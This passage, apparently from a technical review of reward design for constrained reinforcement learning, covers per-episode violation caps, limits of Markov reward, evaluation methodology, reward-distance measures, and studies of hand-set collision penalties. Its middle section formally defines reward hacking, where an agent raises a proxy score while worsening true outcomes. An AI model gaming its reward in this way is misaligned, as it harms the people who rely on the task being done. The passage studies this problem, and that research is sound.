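The coin toss ranks first under one formula and third under the other. When u is a weighted sum, the two formulas agree, so no choice of penalty weight can reward an agent for spreading its violations evenly rather than concentrating them in a few terrible episodes. Singh and colleagues add that a graph of average return against average violations does not distinguish such agents either, so they compared worst episodes when they tested per-episode objectives in the survival game Craftax.

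A per-episode cap also requires the agent to remember its violations. Suppose the usual return is 6, and in half of all episodes an unavoidable accident causes 1 violation early on. The agent later reaches a shortcut that adds 1 to its return and 1 to its violations. If it always takes the shortcut, it scores 7 in episodes without an accident and 0 in the others, where its 2 violations exceed the cap, for an average of 3.5. If it never takes the shortcut, it scores 6. The best policy is to take the shortcut only when there has been no accident, which averages 6.5. An agent whose state is only its current position cannot follow that policy, because both kinds of episode look the same when it reaches the shortcut.

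Once the state includes the running totals, an ordinary reward can express the per-episode objective. After each step, the designer pays the agent the change in its score:

reward = u(totals after the step) − u(totals before it)

The intermediate scores cancel, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping, but the designer does not reset the final value to 0 here. If the starting score is 0, the rewards therefore add up to the episode's final score. An agent with a return of 5 and 1 violation loses 5 as soon as it commits a second violation. The cancellation is exact only without discounting.

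The flaw in this simple u is that a third violation doesn't lower the score, which is already 0. To avoid this, Singh and colleagues multiply the task return by a factor that is close to 1 while the episode is within its budget and close to 0 afterwards, and subtract a further amount for every violation.

A harsher version makes the reward minus infinity once the budget is overspent. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) attributes this design to Sootla and colleagues, who wanted the agent to comply with probability 1. The design doesn't help if some overspending is unavoidable, because every policy then has an expected return of minus infinity and the agent has no basis for choosing the least harmful one. The 2026 paper keeps its rewards bounded, partly because its proofs require it.

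An agent that keeps a record of its cost may still need a suitable reward. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) tested the cost record and a reward penalty separately. In a gridworld, the agent performed well and met its constraint only when it had both. In a driving simulation, the record alone produced a safe but overcautious policy.

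### Tasks that no reward function captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks a designer can express with a Markov reward, whether or not it includes a weighted penalty. A Markov reward depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each kind, they prove that some environments have tasks no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may choose any of the four directions but must keep to it. The state is only the agent's square, so the reward cannot depend on which way the agent moved last.

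Their proof is easiest to follow in an example with two states and two actions, where the agent must use each action exactly once. It can be restated as a problem of fairness. An agent hands out one treat in the morning and one in the afternoon, and it must give one to Ann and one to Ben, in either order. Let m be the reward for the morning choice and a the reward for the afternoon choice. If both orders are optimal, they have the same total T:

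m(Ann) + a(Ben) = T

m(Ben) + a(Ann) = T

Adding these and rearranging gives

[m(Ann) + a(Ann)] + [m(Ben) + a(Ben)] = 2T

Neither bracket can be more than T, because T is the best total available, so both must equal T. Giving both treats to Ann is then just as good as sharing them, and no choice of rewards can prevent this.

The problem disappears if the afternoon state records who had the morning treat, because the designer can then subtract 1 for a repeat. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) states explicitly that the theorem covers rewards that are Markov on the environment's own states. Another solution is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, some set of rewards can mark it out. Here, one reward could count Ann's treats and another Ben's, with a minimum of 1 for each. But if the minimum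 applies to the average, an agent that may randomise can meet it by tossing a coin each morning and giving both treats to the winner.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues tested how often such tasks arise by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the proportion of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or detects when none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment. Finally, they prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments separately even though no single reward works in both.

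Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter test, under which a reward expresses an objective only if both rank all policies in the same order, not just if they share the same best policy. They prove that a weighted sum is the only way to combine several rewards that passes this test. Caps on average cost, priority orderings and the max–min criterion all fail, except in special cases where the objectives do not really conflict.

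Skalse and Abate reach a similar result for attitudes to risk. A cautious designer might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a curved function to the return. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such a curve across every conceivable trajectory. A Markov reward may still reproduce it in an environment where few trajectories can occur.

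Their third class of tasks concerns what an agent could do, as in the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". A robot can break this rule by letting a door lock behind it, even if it never needs to go back. A designer who knows the building can penalise every state from which the robot cannot return, but those states differ between buildings, so no single reward expresses the rule everywhere.

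This is compatible with the embedding theorem, under which a large enough weight makes a penalty behave like a priority ordering, because the theorem concerns only the best policy. With policies A and B, a weight of 3 makes B best, as a priority ordering would. But suppose training has so far produced two imperfect policies, one that returns 6.4 with 0.2 violations on average and one that returns 0 with 0.1. A priority ordering ranks the second higher. At λ = 3, the first scores 5.8 and the second −0.3, so the penalty pushes the agent towards the first. λ would have to exceed 64 to reverse this, and higher still if the two violation rates were closer.

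Skalse and Abate accept that a suitable reward can make any single deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. They prefer the stricter test because agents in complex environments seldom find the best policy, so the ranking of the other policies affects what the agents learn. This is a good reason to use the test in a large simulation, but a much weaker one in a small gridworld that researchers can solve exactly.

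### Is one number enough?

These results bear on a dispute about reward. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a single reward is enough to explain intelligence and its associated abilities. They held that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and they regarded methods designed for several objectives as solutions to special cases. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that a single reward is the special case, a list of rewards with only one entry. Singh and colleagues credit an earlier paper by Vamplew (2018) with the argument that ethical, legal and safety constraints are competing objectives that a weighted sum cannot serve.

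Some of the objections in the 2021 reply depend on what the state contains and how large the weight may be. The reply is right that no weight on a fixed penalty can select a policy in a dent in the graph, such as policy C. But C becomes optimal under an ordinary reward once the state includes the running totals and the designer rewards changes in u. The reply also says that no single number can represent a priority ordering. This is true of the complete ranking, but in a finite environment a large enough weight still selects the policy that the ordering ranks first.

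The reply is more persuasive when the designer changes their mind. Suppose an agent has trained with λ = 3 and the designer then lowers λ to 1. If the agent recorded returns and violations separately, it can calculate that A is now worth 8 and B is still worth 6. If it received only the combined reward, it has only A's old value of 4 and cannot calculate how much penalty was subtracted to reach it, so it has to learn again. A larger weight or a longer memory of past totals would not supply the missing information.

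Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives that act on different timescales. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. This is evidence about how animals evolved, but it doesn't show whether a designer could get the same behaviour from a single reward.

Silver and his co-authors were right about weighted combinations, but their claim about attitudes to risk holds only if the state includes enough history, which increases the number of states. For example, a grid of 100 squares needs 500 states if the agent must also track whether it has committed 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 violations. Abel, Dabney, Singh, Precup and colleagues leave out rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast.

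### Harms missing from the list

Separate rewards are no help if the designer has left a harm out of all of them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal account of this problem. They call the written reward the proxy and compare it with a true reward that covers everything the designer cares about. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

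J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. Switching from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the real outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores more than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. If it rewards the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room, because the kitchen is not worth more than the attic or the bedroom.

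Randomising removes even this protection. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, has a proxy score of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5. One that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1. The general theorem says that if an agent can follow any randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only in two situations. Either it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards makes no distinction between policies at all. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second of these.)

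This is because expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two sets of weights rank policies differently, some small shift in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely can make that shift. The theorem still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, are considered.

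Skalse and colleagues offer the reassurance that a finite set of policies always allows some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions, requiring that the policies' frequencies not all lie on one line. The frequencies of only two policies always do, so any proxy that distinguishes the two either agrees with the true reward or reverses it.

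An incomplete list of harms produces a hackable proxy of this kind. In the courier example, the list left out damage to the flower bed, so the route through it scored 5 and the safe route scored 2. If that damage is worth 4, the route through the flower bed has a true return of 1, and the proxy ranks the two routes in the wrong order.

The definition is strict, as its authors acknowledge, and a hackable proxy need not lead to bad behaviour. Suppose the damage to the flowers is worth only 2. The flower-bed route then has a true return of 3, which makes it better than the safe route. The proxy is still hackable, because a policy that quits half the time and otherwise takes the flower-bed route scores 2.5 against the safe route's 2, but has a true return of only 1.5. A courier trained to maximise its score would have no reason to settle on that policy, since always taking the flower-bed route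 scores higher.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking closer to what designers worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a lower true return than the base policy. If the courier's base policy has a true return of 2, optimising the proxy is reward hacking when the flowers are worth 4 but not when they are worth 2. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the 2022 one. The definition also requires the designer to have a base policy worth comparing with.

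Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should limit which policies an agent can adopt, limit how hard it optimises, or look beyond reward maximisation, and they list constrained reinforcement learning among the alternatives. A constraint removes the exchange rate between listed harms and the task, but it does not cover harms missing from the list. For example, a courier that must break no fences but is otherwise free to maximise its return will still go through the flower bed.

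## How a comparison of reward functions is run and scored

Researchers compare reward designs by training agents under each one and counting the agents' violations. A careless comparison can favour almost any design.

### Setting up the experiment

Researchers first choose a dilemma, a task in which a harmful act earns more task reward than the harmless alternatives. Singh and colleagues built three in the survival game Craftax. In No Killing, cows and other harmless creatures are easy food, but killing one is a violation. In Sustainability, wood is valuable, but each unit the agent collects beyond the eighth in an episode is a violation. In Proportional Force, killing a hostile creature from more than five tiles away is a violation. A dilemma should also include a harmless way to do well, because otherwise the agent can avoid violations only by giving up on the task. In No Killing, the agent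 can grow plants for food.

The researchers then train an agent on the task reward alone to confirm that it commits the violation. In Craftax, such an agent killed a harmless creature in 95% of No Killing episodes and took about five units of wood too many in each Sustainability episode. Without this check, an absence of violations might mean only that the agent had no reason to commit them.

Next, researchers keep everything except the reward design the same. Singh and colleagues trained every agent for a billion steps with the same learning algorithm, network and settings. Their per-episode objective needs the running totals as an extra input. That input might help an agent whatever its objective, so they also gave it to some of the agents trained with weighted penalties.

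Researchers test each design with a range of weights or caps, because a single value might be a bad choice and so a poor test of the design. Singh and colleagues tried five penalty weights and four caps. At each setting they trained three agents from different random seeds, which fix the chance events in a training run. The whole study took 183 runs of about three hours each.

Finally, every agent plays in the same scoring environment, where the detector counts violations but doesn't change the reward or end the episode. This matters most for agents trained with termination. If training episodes end at the first violation, the training log may never record more than one per episode, even if the agent would otherwise commit many. The agent also never learns how to act after a violation, so it may behave badly from then on. The detector counts any later violations too, which is fair if nothing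 will stop the agent once it is deployed.

### Why an agent's own return cannot be its score

An agent's return depends on the reward function under test. The courier that breaks a fence on every delivery at λ = 3 has a return of 3, while the one that takes the safe route at λ = 5 has a return of 2. Scoring the couriers by their own returns would therefore rank the first courier higher.

Doubling every number in a reward function doubles the return without changing the agent's behaviour. Under the Lagrangian method, λ changes during training, so an agent's penalised return isn't comparable even with its own return from an earlier batch.

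A comparison should report task return and violations separately, in the same units for every agent. The courier with λ = 3 then has a task return of 6 and one violation, and the courier with λ = 5 has a task return of 2 and no violations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends plotting each reward component separately, alongside task measures that the reward leaves out. It also suggests checking how closely reward correlates with those measures across episodes, and warns that average reward can improve while the worst outcomes get worse.

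### Choosing a measure

The simplest summary of violations is the mean number per episode. Other summaries include the share of episodes with any violation and the worst-decile mean, which is the average number of violations in the tenth of episodes with the most.

Suppose two agents have the same task return. Agent A commits 1 violation in every episode. Agent B commits 10 violations in a tenth of its episodes and none in the rest.

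| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean violations | 1 | 1 |
| Share of episodes with any violation | 100% | 10% |
| Worst-decile mean | 1 | 10 |

Agents A and B tie on the mean, B does better on the share of episodes, and A does better on the worst decile. Because the ranking depends on the measure, researchers should choose the main measure before they see the results.

Singh and colleagues favour per-episode measures for ethical violations, because good conduct in one episode doesn't bring back a creature killed in another. They consider the mean right for something like a bandwidth budget, where only long-run use matters. But their argument doesn't show that B is worse than A. If each violation kills one creature, both agents kill 100 in 100 episodes, and good conduct brings none of them back. The worst decile is the better measure when harms compound within an episode,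 as when an agent cuts down the last trees in a forest. It is also better when each episode affects a different group of people and the designer wants to protect each group from disaster.

The worst-decile mean can also fail to reveal a disaster. An agent that committed 100 violations in one episode out of a hundred would have a mean of 1 and a worst-decile mean of 10, the same as B. Researchers could easily miss that episode in a short test. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 98 dilemmas modelled on the trolley problem, uses 100 test episodes by default. An agent with a 1% chance of disaster in each episode has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without one. Singh and colleagues used about 2,400 episodes per setting, which makes such a miss very unlikely.

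Rosen and colleagues combine an agent's scores on several ranked norms into one number. In their example with two norms, the higher-ranked norm has a weight of 200 and the lower a weight of 1. Each norm's score is an average over episodes. A and B would therefore score equally on a norm based on the number of deaths, but B would score better on one based only on whether anyone died.

An agent can reduce its violations by doing less, however they are measured. Researchers therefore compare designs using settings from each sweep that give about the same task return. Suppose a penalty agent earns a return of 8 with 0.5 violations per episode, and a constrained agent earns 5 with 0.2, so neither is better on both measures. If the researchers raise the cap on violations until the constrained agent also earns 8, and it then commits 0.9 violations per episode, the penalty is better at that return.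 The constraint might still be better at a return of 5.

Agents can be matched on return only as closely as the sweep allows. Singh and colleagues compared a per-episode agent that returned 34.2 with the nearest penalty agent, which returned 35.3. The mismatch probably counted against the penalty agent, because higher returns in that sweep generally came with more violations, although they describe it as generous to that agent.

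### Faults that distort the result

Some detectors count only the first violation. Craftax's achievement flags, for example, record each type of kill only once per episode. If all of B's victims were of one type, a detector based on these flags would cut B's mean from 1 to 0.1 and leave A's at 1, so B would look ten times safer than A. Singh and colleagues count deaths directly. They tested their detector on one policy that never attacked and another that always did. The detector can still miss a kill if a new creature takes the dead one's slot in the same step.

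A dilemma cannot distinguish between reward designs if it gives the agent little incentive to break the rule. In Proportional Force, even the agent trained on task reward alone made a forbidden long-range kill only about once in 70,000 steps. Every design had almost no violations, including designs that might have failed if the incentive had been stronger.

Many test episodes do not make up for too few training runs. If three agents play 800 episodes each, researchers learn a lot about those agents but little about how a fourth might turn out. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations either way, compared with about 0.7 for ten runs. One of the Sustainability runs collapsed, which is hard to interpret with only three runs per setting.

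Researchers may also tune their favoured method more carefully than its rivals. Using identical settings for every method prevents this, but those settings may suit one method better than another. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, instead trained three learning algorithms on each reward function, each with 18 combinations of settings and 10 seeds, and averaged the results. This took 540 runs per reward function, which is practical only in a small world such as their 4 × 4 grid.

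The convex hull provides another check on tuning. On a graph of average return against average violations, no policy can lie beyond the hull, and well-trained penalty agents lie on it. If a new method appears to do much better on this graph than a full sweep of penalty weights, the penalty agents were probably trained poorly. Singh and colleagues made this check and found that their methods shared an edge.

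Testing agents only in the environment where they trained can hide a faulty reward. Suppose a robot should park in the garage, or on the drive if the garage is full, and on the lawn only as a last resort. A reward that ranks the lawn above the drive produces correct behaviour until the garage is full. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an abstract version of this case as a reason to examine the reward function itself.

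### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues also point out that a badly behaved agent may have a good reward and a learning algorithm that failed to optimise it. Their measure, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), avoids this confusion because it needs no training. It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

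In this formula, s, a and s′ are a state, an action and the next state, while S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random. The added terms cancel any potential-based shaping, so two reward functions have a distance of 0 if they differ only by a fence penalty that is later offset in full.

EPIC then compares the two standardised rewards over a chosen collection of moves. It calculates their correlation ρ, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and −1 when they are exact opposites:

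distance = √((1 − ρ) ÷ 2)

The distance runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues proved that it gives an upper bound on regret, the true return an agent loses by following the best policy for the wrong reward. With γ = 0.99, this bound is at least 1,600 times the product of the distance and the size of the true reward, so it guarantees little unless the distance is tiny.

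They also tested EPIC in a maze where an agent must go round a wall to reach a goal. Using moves from random exploration, they compared the true reward with four learned rewards and one they designed to fool the measure. They then trained agents on each reward, with nine seeds, in the original maze and one with the wall moved.

| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward | True return, original maze | True return, new maze |
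| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial method, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial method, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage (designed to fool EPIC) | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the learned rewards, a small distance predicted a good return in both mazes. The Mirage reward matches the true reward everywhere except near one rarely visited spot, where it gives a higher reward than it does at the goal. Random exploration seldom reached that spot, so Mirage looked closer to the true reward than any learned reward did. Adding moves from an expert raised Mirage's distance to 0.40. Rare harms pose the same problem, because a reward that omits a rare harm will look almost perfect on moves that seldom include that harm.

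EPIC can also report a difference between two rewards that rank every policy identically. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, corrected this with a family of measures (the name stands for standardised reward comparison). Their method has three steps:

1. Replace each reward with a standard form. One option is c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)], where S′ is the next state that the environment produces and V is the expected return of a fixed policy, such as acting at random. This is how much better an action is than that policy's average choice.
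2. Divide the result by its overall size, so that doubling a reward makes no difference.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The distance is provably 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and it gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. The proofs cover only finite worlds. Calculating the distance requires at least samples of how the environment responds to actions, which EPIC does not need.

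Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random worlds with 32 states and 4 actions. A STARC measure correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In Reacher, a continuous task, sampling noise made the estimates much less accurate. The estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, although the measure still ranked the test rewards in the expected order.

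The courier shows why a smaller distance need not mean a safer agent. Suppose the true damage to the fence is worth 5, and treat the courier's task as a single choice between the shortcut, the safe route and quitting. With the formula above, a random fixed policy and ordinary straight-line distance, the results are:

| Reward | Shortcut | Safe route | Quit | Best choice | STARC distance from true reward |
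| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward (λ = 5) | 1 | 2 | 0 | Safe route | 0 |
| λ = 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Shortcut | 0.83 |
| λ = 10 | −4 | 2 | 0 | Safe route | 1.16 |

The reward with λ = 10 is further from the true reward than the reward with λ = 3, because it makes quitting much better than the shortcut when quitting is actually slightly worse. That error could matter in a partly trained agent. But the best policy under λ = 3 breaks the fence, so λ = 10 is the better choice if the agent will find the best policy.

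### Checking a reward against a person's ranking

EPIC and STARC need a true reward for comparison. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accordingly recommends such distances when ground-truth rewards are available. Designers of ethical rewards rarely have one. Muslimani and colleagues' 2025 paper introduces a substitute, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a reward function with a person's ranking of trajectories. It uses a standard statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

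(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In the driving example, a safe trip is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, which gives a score of (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. The score gives the disagreement over a 10% risk of a crash the same weight as any other pair. The reward would rank the gamble below staying parked only if a crash were worth less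 than −90.

For the same reason, the coefficient cannot distinguish between the courier's two faulty rewards. If a person ranks the options as the true reward does, λ = 3 and λ = 10 each put one of the three pairs in the wrong order and score 0.33, although only λ = 3 leads to a broken fence.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had worked on or studied reinforcement learning. Participants picked the better of two reward functions for a simulated animal that needs food and water. They were right 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it. However, the "expert" ranking used to calculate the coefficient came from the task's own success measure, which was also used to judge the answers. The study therefore shows that people can use a good coefficient, but it doesn't show whether a human ranking would produce one.

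A later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated moon landing, based on one researcher's preferences between pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when participants had seen the score and 20% when they hadn't. The group that hadn't seen it had only five people, and its standard error of 0.20 implies that one person's reward worked almost every time while the other four rewards almost never did.

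The coefficient also depends on which trajectories people rank. In the food-and-water task, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200, but Muslimani and colleagues warn that a narrow selection can miss faults that appear in other trajectories. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient to compare learned rewards with a known true reward in tasks where training is too expensive. It argues that the coefficient is suitable because it reflects how a reward ranks all the test trajectories, not just the best ones. That breadth can be a drawback for a designer worried about one serious harm, since many correct rankings of harmless trajectories can outweigh a wrong ranking of the harmful one.

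EPIC and STARC are most useful for screening penalties before training. They cannot compare a penalty with a cap on average cost, because they take reward functions as input and such a cap generally has no equivalent reward function. To compare those two designs, researchers still have to train agents under both.

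## Studies of reward functions written by hand

A few researchers have studied how well people choose the numbers in a reward function. Much of the evidence on harm comes from self-driving cars, where the designer must decide how bad a collision is compared with a late arrival.

### Collision penalties for self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten of them in depth. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so the reviewers asked the other nine papers' authors for the missing details. Most collision penalties were between 10 and 1,000. The harshest was 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed in metres per second, and the mildest was 0.00002 for a completely wrecked car.

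These figures mean little until they are set against the reward for progress. Knox and colleagues therefore estimated the return for three drives. In one the car arrives, in another it drives well but crashes halfway, and in the third it stays parked. They assumed that any reasonable person would rather leave a car parked than have it crash. Here are their estimates for five of the rewards:

| Task | Collision penalty | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
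| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turning at an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| City driving, first paper | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving, second paper | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |

The first three rewards have the same collision penalty of 10, but only the first ranks parking above crashing. At the roundabout, the car earns up to 5 points for speed every tenth of a second, so half a trip is worth over 600. The collision penalty there would have to exceed 661.5 for parking to be the better choice.

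The crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards that allowed this test. One of the seven came from a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by the standards of real roads. The other two rewards still make driving worthwhile when crashes are very frequent. At the intersection, a crash scores 9.1 less than staying parked and an arrival scores 1.8 more, so driving is worthwhile if the car completes more than about five turns per crash. Under the reward with the harshest penalty, the threshold is about 25 successful trips per crash, or roughly one crash per kilometre. That is 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States.

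The penalty in the intersection reward would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 to require driving even as safe as a drunk teenager's. A rate per kilometre is a harsh standard for a 20-metre turn, because accidents are more likely there than on open road, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

All nine rewards rank arriving above both crashing and waiting, so a car that can reliably arrive gets the highest reward by doing so. The trade-off matters when the car has to choose between waiting and risking a crash.

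There is also an argument for a lenient penalty, because a car that is learning to drive crashes often and a realistic penalty could teach it never to move, like the courier that quits. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves, or start with a policy that already drives fairly well.

They suggest finding the true value by measuring everything in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure it uses to weigh small risks of death against costs. If a trip is worth $20 to everyone involved, an agent rewarded in dollars would accept at most one death in 580,000 trips. A penalty of 10 also puts a price on life, without anyone having to defend it, though some people will object to any such price.

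### Thirty designers in a small world

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They chose numbers, trained a car, and changed the numbers until it drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people design rewards by trial and error. The participants came from four US research universities, and most were doctoral students. The researchers call them experts, although passing an in-depth course was enough to qualify.

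The Hungry Thirsty task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and should spend as many as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

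Participants could have used a reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, which matches the goal exactly and which every available algorithm could learn from. Yet 97% of them added other rewards or penalties as hints. The 30 participants tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and 16 submitted one whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and assigned them rewards of 1 and −1. The participant assigned 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns the agent 0.3 on most steps. If it goes to the food, it ends up walking back thirsty at −1 per step.

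Most participants (83%) set rewards by judging how good or bad each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Hungry Thirsty has no ethical content, but a designer who ranks harms by seriousness and gives each a number could easily make the same mistake. Even if the ranking is sensible, a penalty may be too small to deter anything.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

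Trial and error can also produce a reward that works only with the algorithm the designer used. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. They retrained agents on every reward that participants had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 over all of training and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

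Booth and colleagues summarise this as 68% of experts overfitting, but those 15 people were only half of the 30 participants. The test also did not account for the algorithm and settings each participant had chosen. It shows that many of the submitted rewards were fragile, but some participants may have chosen poor rewards without overfitting them.

A larger experiment without participants gives clearer evidence. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, ranked the functions by how well the agents did, and repeated this with different settings. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings, again measured by Kendall's tau-b, was only 0.07. When they changed the learning rate, it was 0.11. Random variation between training runs probably accounts for some, but not all, of the disagreement. In 1,000 further runs on one of the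 reward functions, the average score was between 5,000 and 20,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 at 0.8.

A penalty weight that worked in a published experiment may fail with another algorithm, even in the same environment. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and one that helps the agent learn it. Researchers can then tune the learning reward freely and judge every agent by the task reward.

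Another response is to take the written reward less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent considers what else the designer might have meant and acts cautiously. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach because many participants wrote rewards that were correct in easy layouts but wrong in hard ones.

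### Numbers from scientific models

In *ME* (short for "modelled ethics"), Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025) take the numbers in a reward function from mathematical models that specialists already use. They tested this on three drone tasks, each with five randomly generated gridworlds of 20 × 20 squares. For each task, they compared one modelled reward with five that a programmer set by hand, adjusting the numbers after each attempt. Testing all six rewards in each of the 15 worlds took 90 runs.

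In the disaster task, a drone chooses a route for dropping aid. The hand-set reward for flying over one of five badly affected areas was 10, 50 or 100. The modelled reward used published formulas that take a place's wealth, area and population and predict deaths, people affected and financial damage. It multiplied the three predictions to estimate each square's need for aid.

In the wildlife task, a drone crosses a game reserve. The researchers used field data on how mammals react to drones. The hand-set rewards subtracted 10 or 50 for scaring animals away. The modelled reward used the Lotka–Volterra equations, a standard description of how predator and prey populations affect each other. It penalised the difference between the ecosystem with the drone and without it.

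In the healthcare task, a drone takes a defibrillator to someone in cardiac arrest. The hand-set rewards penalised delay, and the modelled reward used a formula for the chance of survival after t minutes:

survival = 0.549 × t^(−0.584)

This gives about 37% after two minutes and 24% after four. All the modelled rewards also included 50 for reaching the destination, a value the researchers chose themselves.

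| Task and measure | Modelled reward against the hand-set average | Against the best hand-set reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disaster: total damage relieved | Better in 4 of 5 worlds | Worse in some worlds |
| Disaster: average damage relieved per square | Better in 3 of 5 worlds | Worse in some worlds |
| Wildlife: changes to populations and their dynamics | Better, with no disturbance in any world | Never worse |
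| Healthcare: expected survival | Better overall | Equal |

The average is a weak baseline because it includes the programmer's early attempts. A designer who tried five rewards would normally deploy the best one, and compared with that one, the modelled reward has a possible advantage only in the wildlife task. Rigley and colleagues instead stress consistency, noting that the hand-set results varied widely with the numbers chosen and that the modelled reward didn't need five attempts. This is an advantage when nobody can measure success well enough to pick the best attempt.

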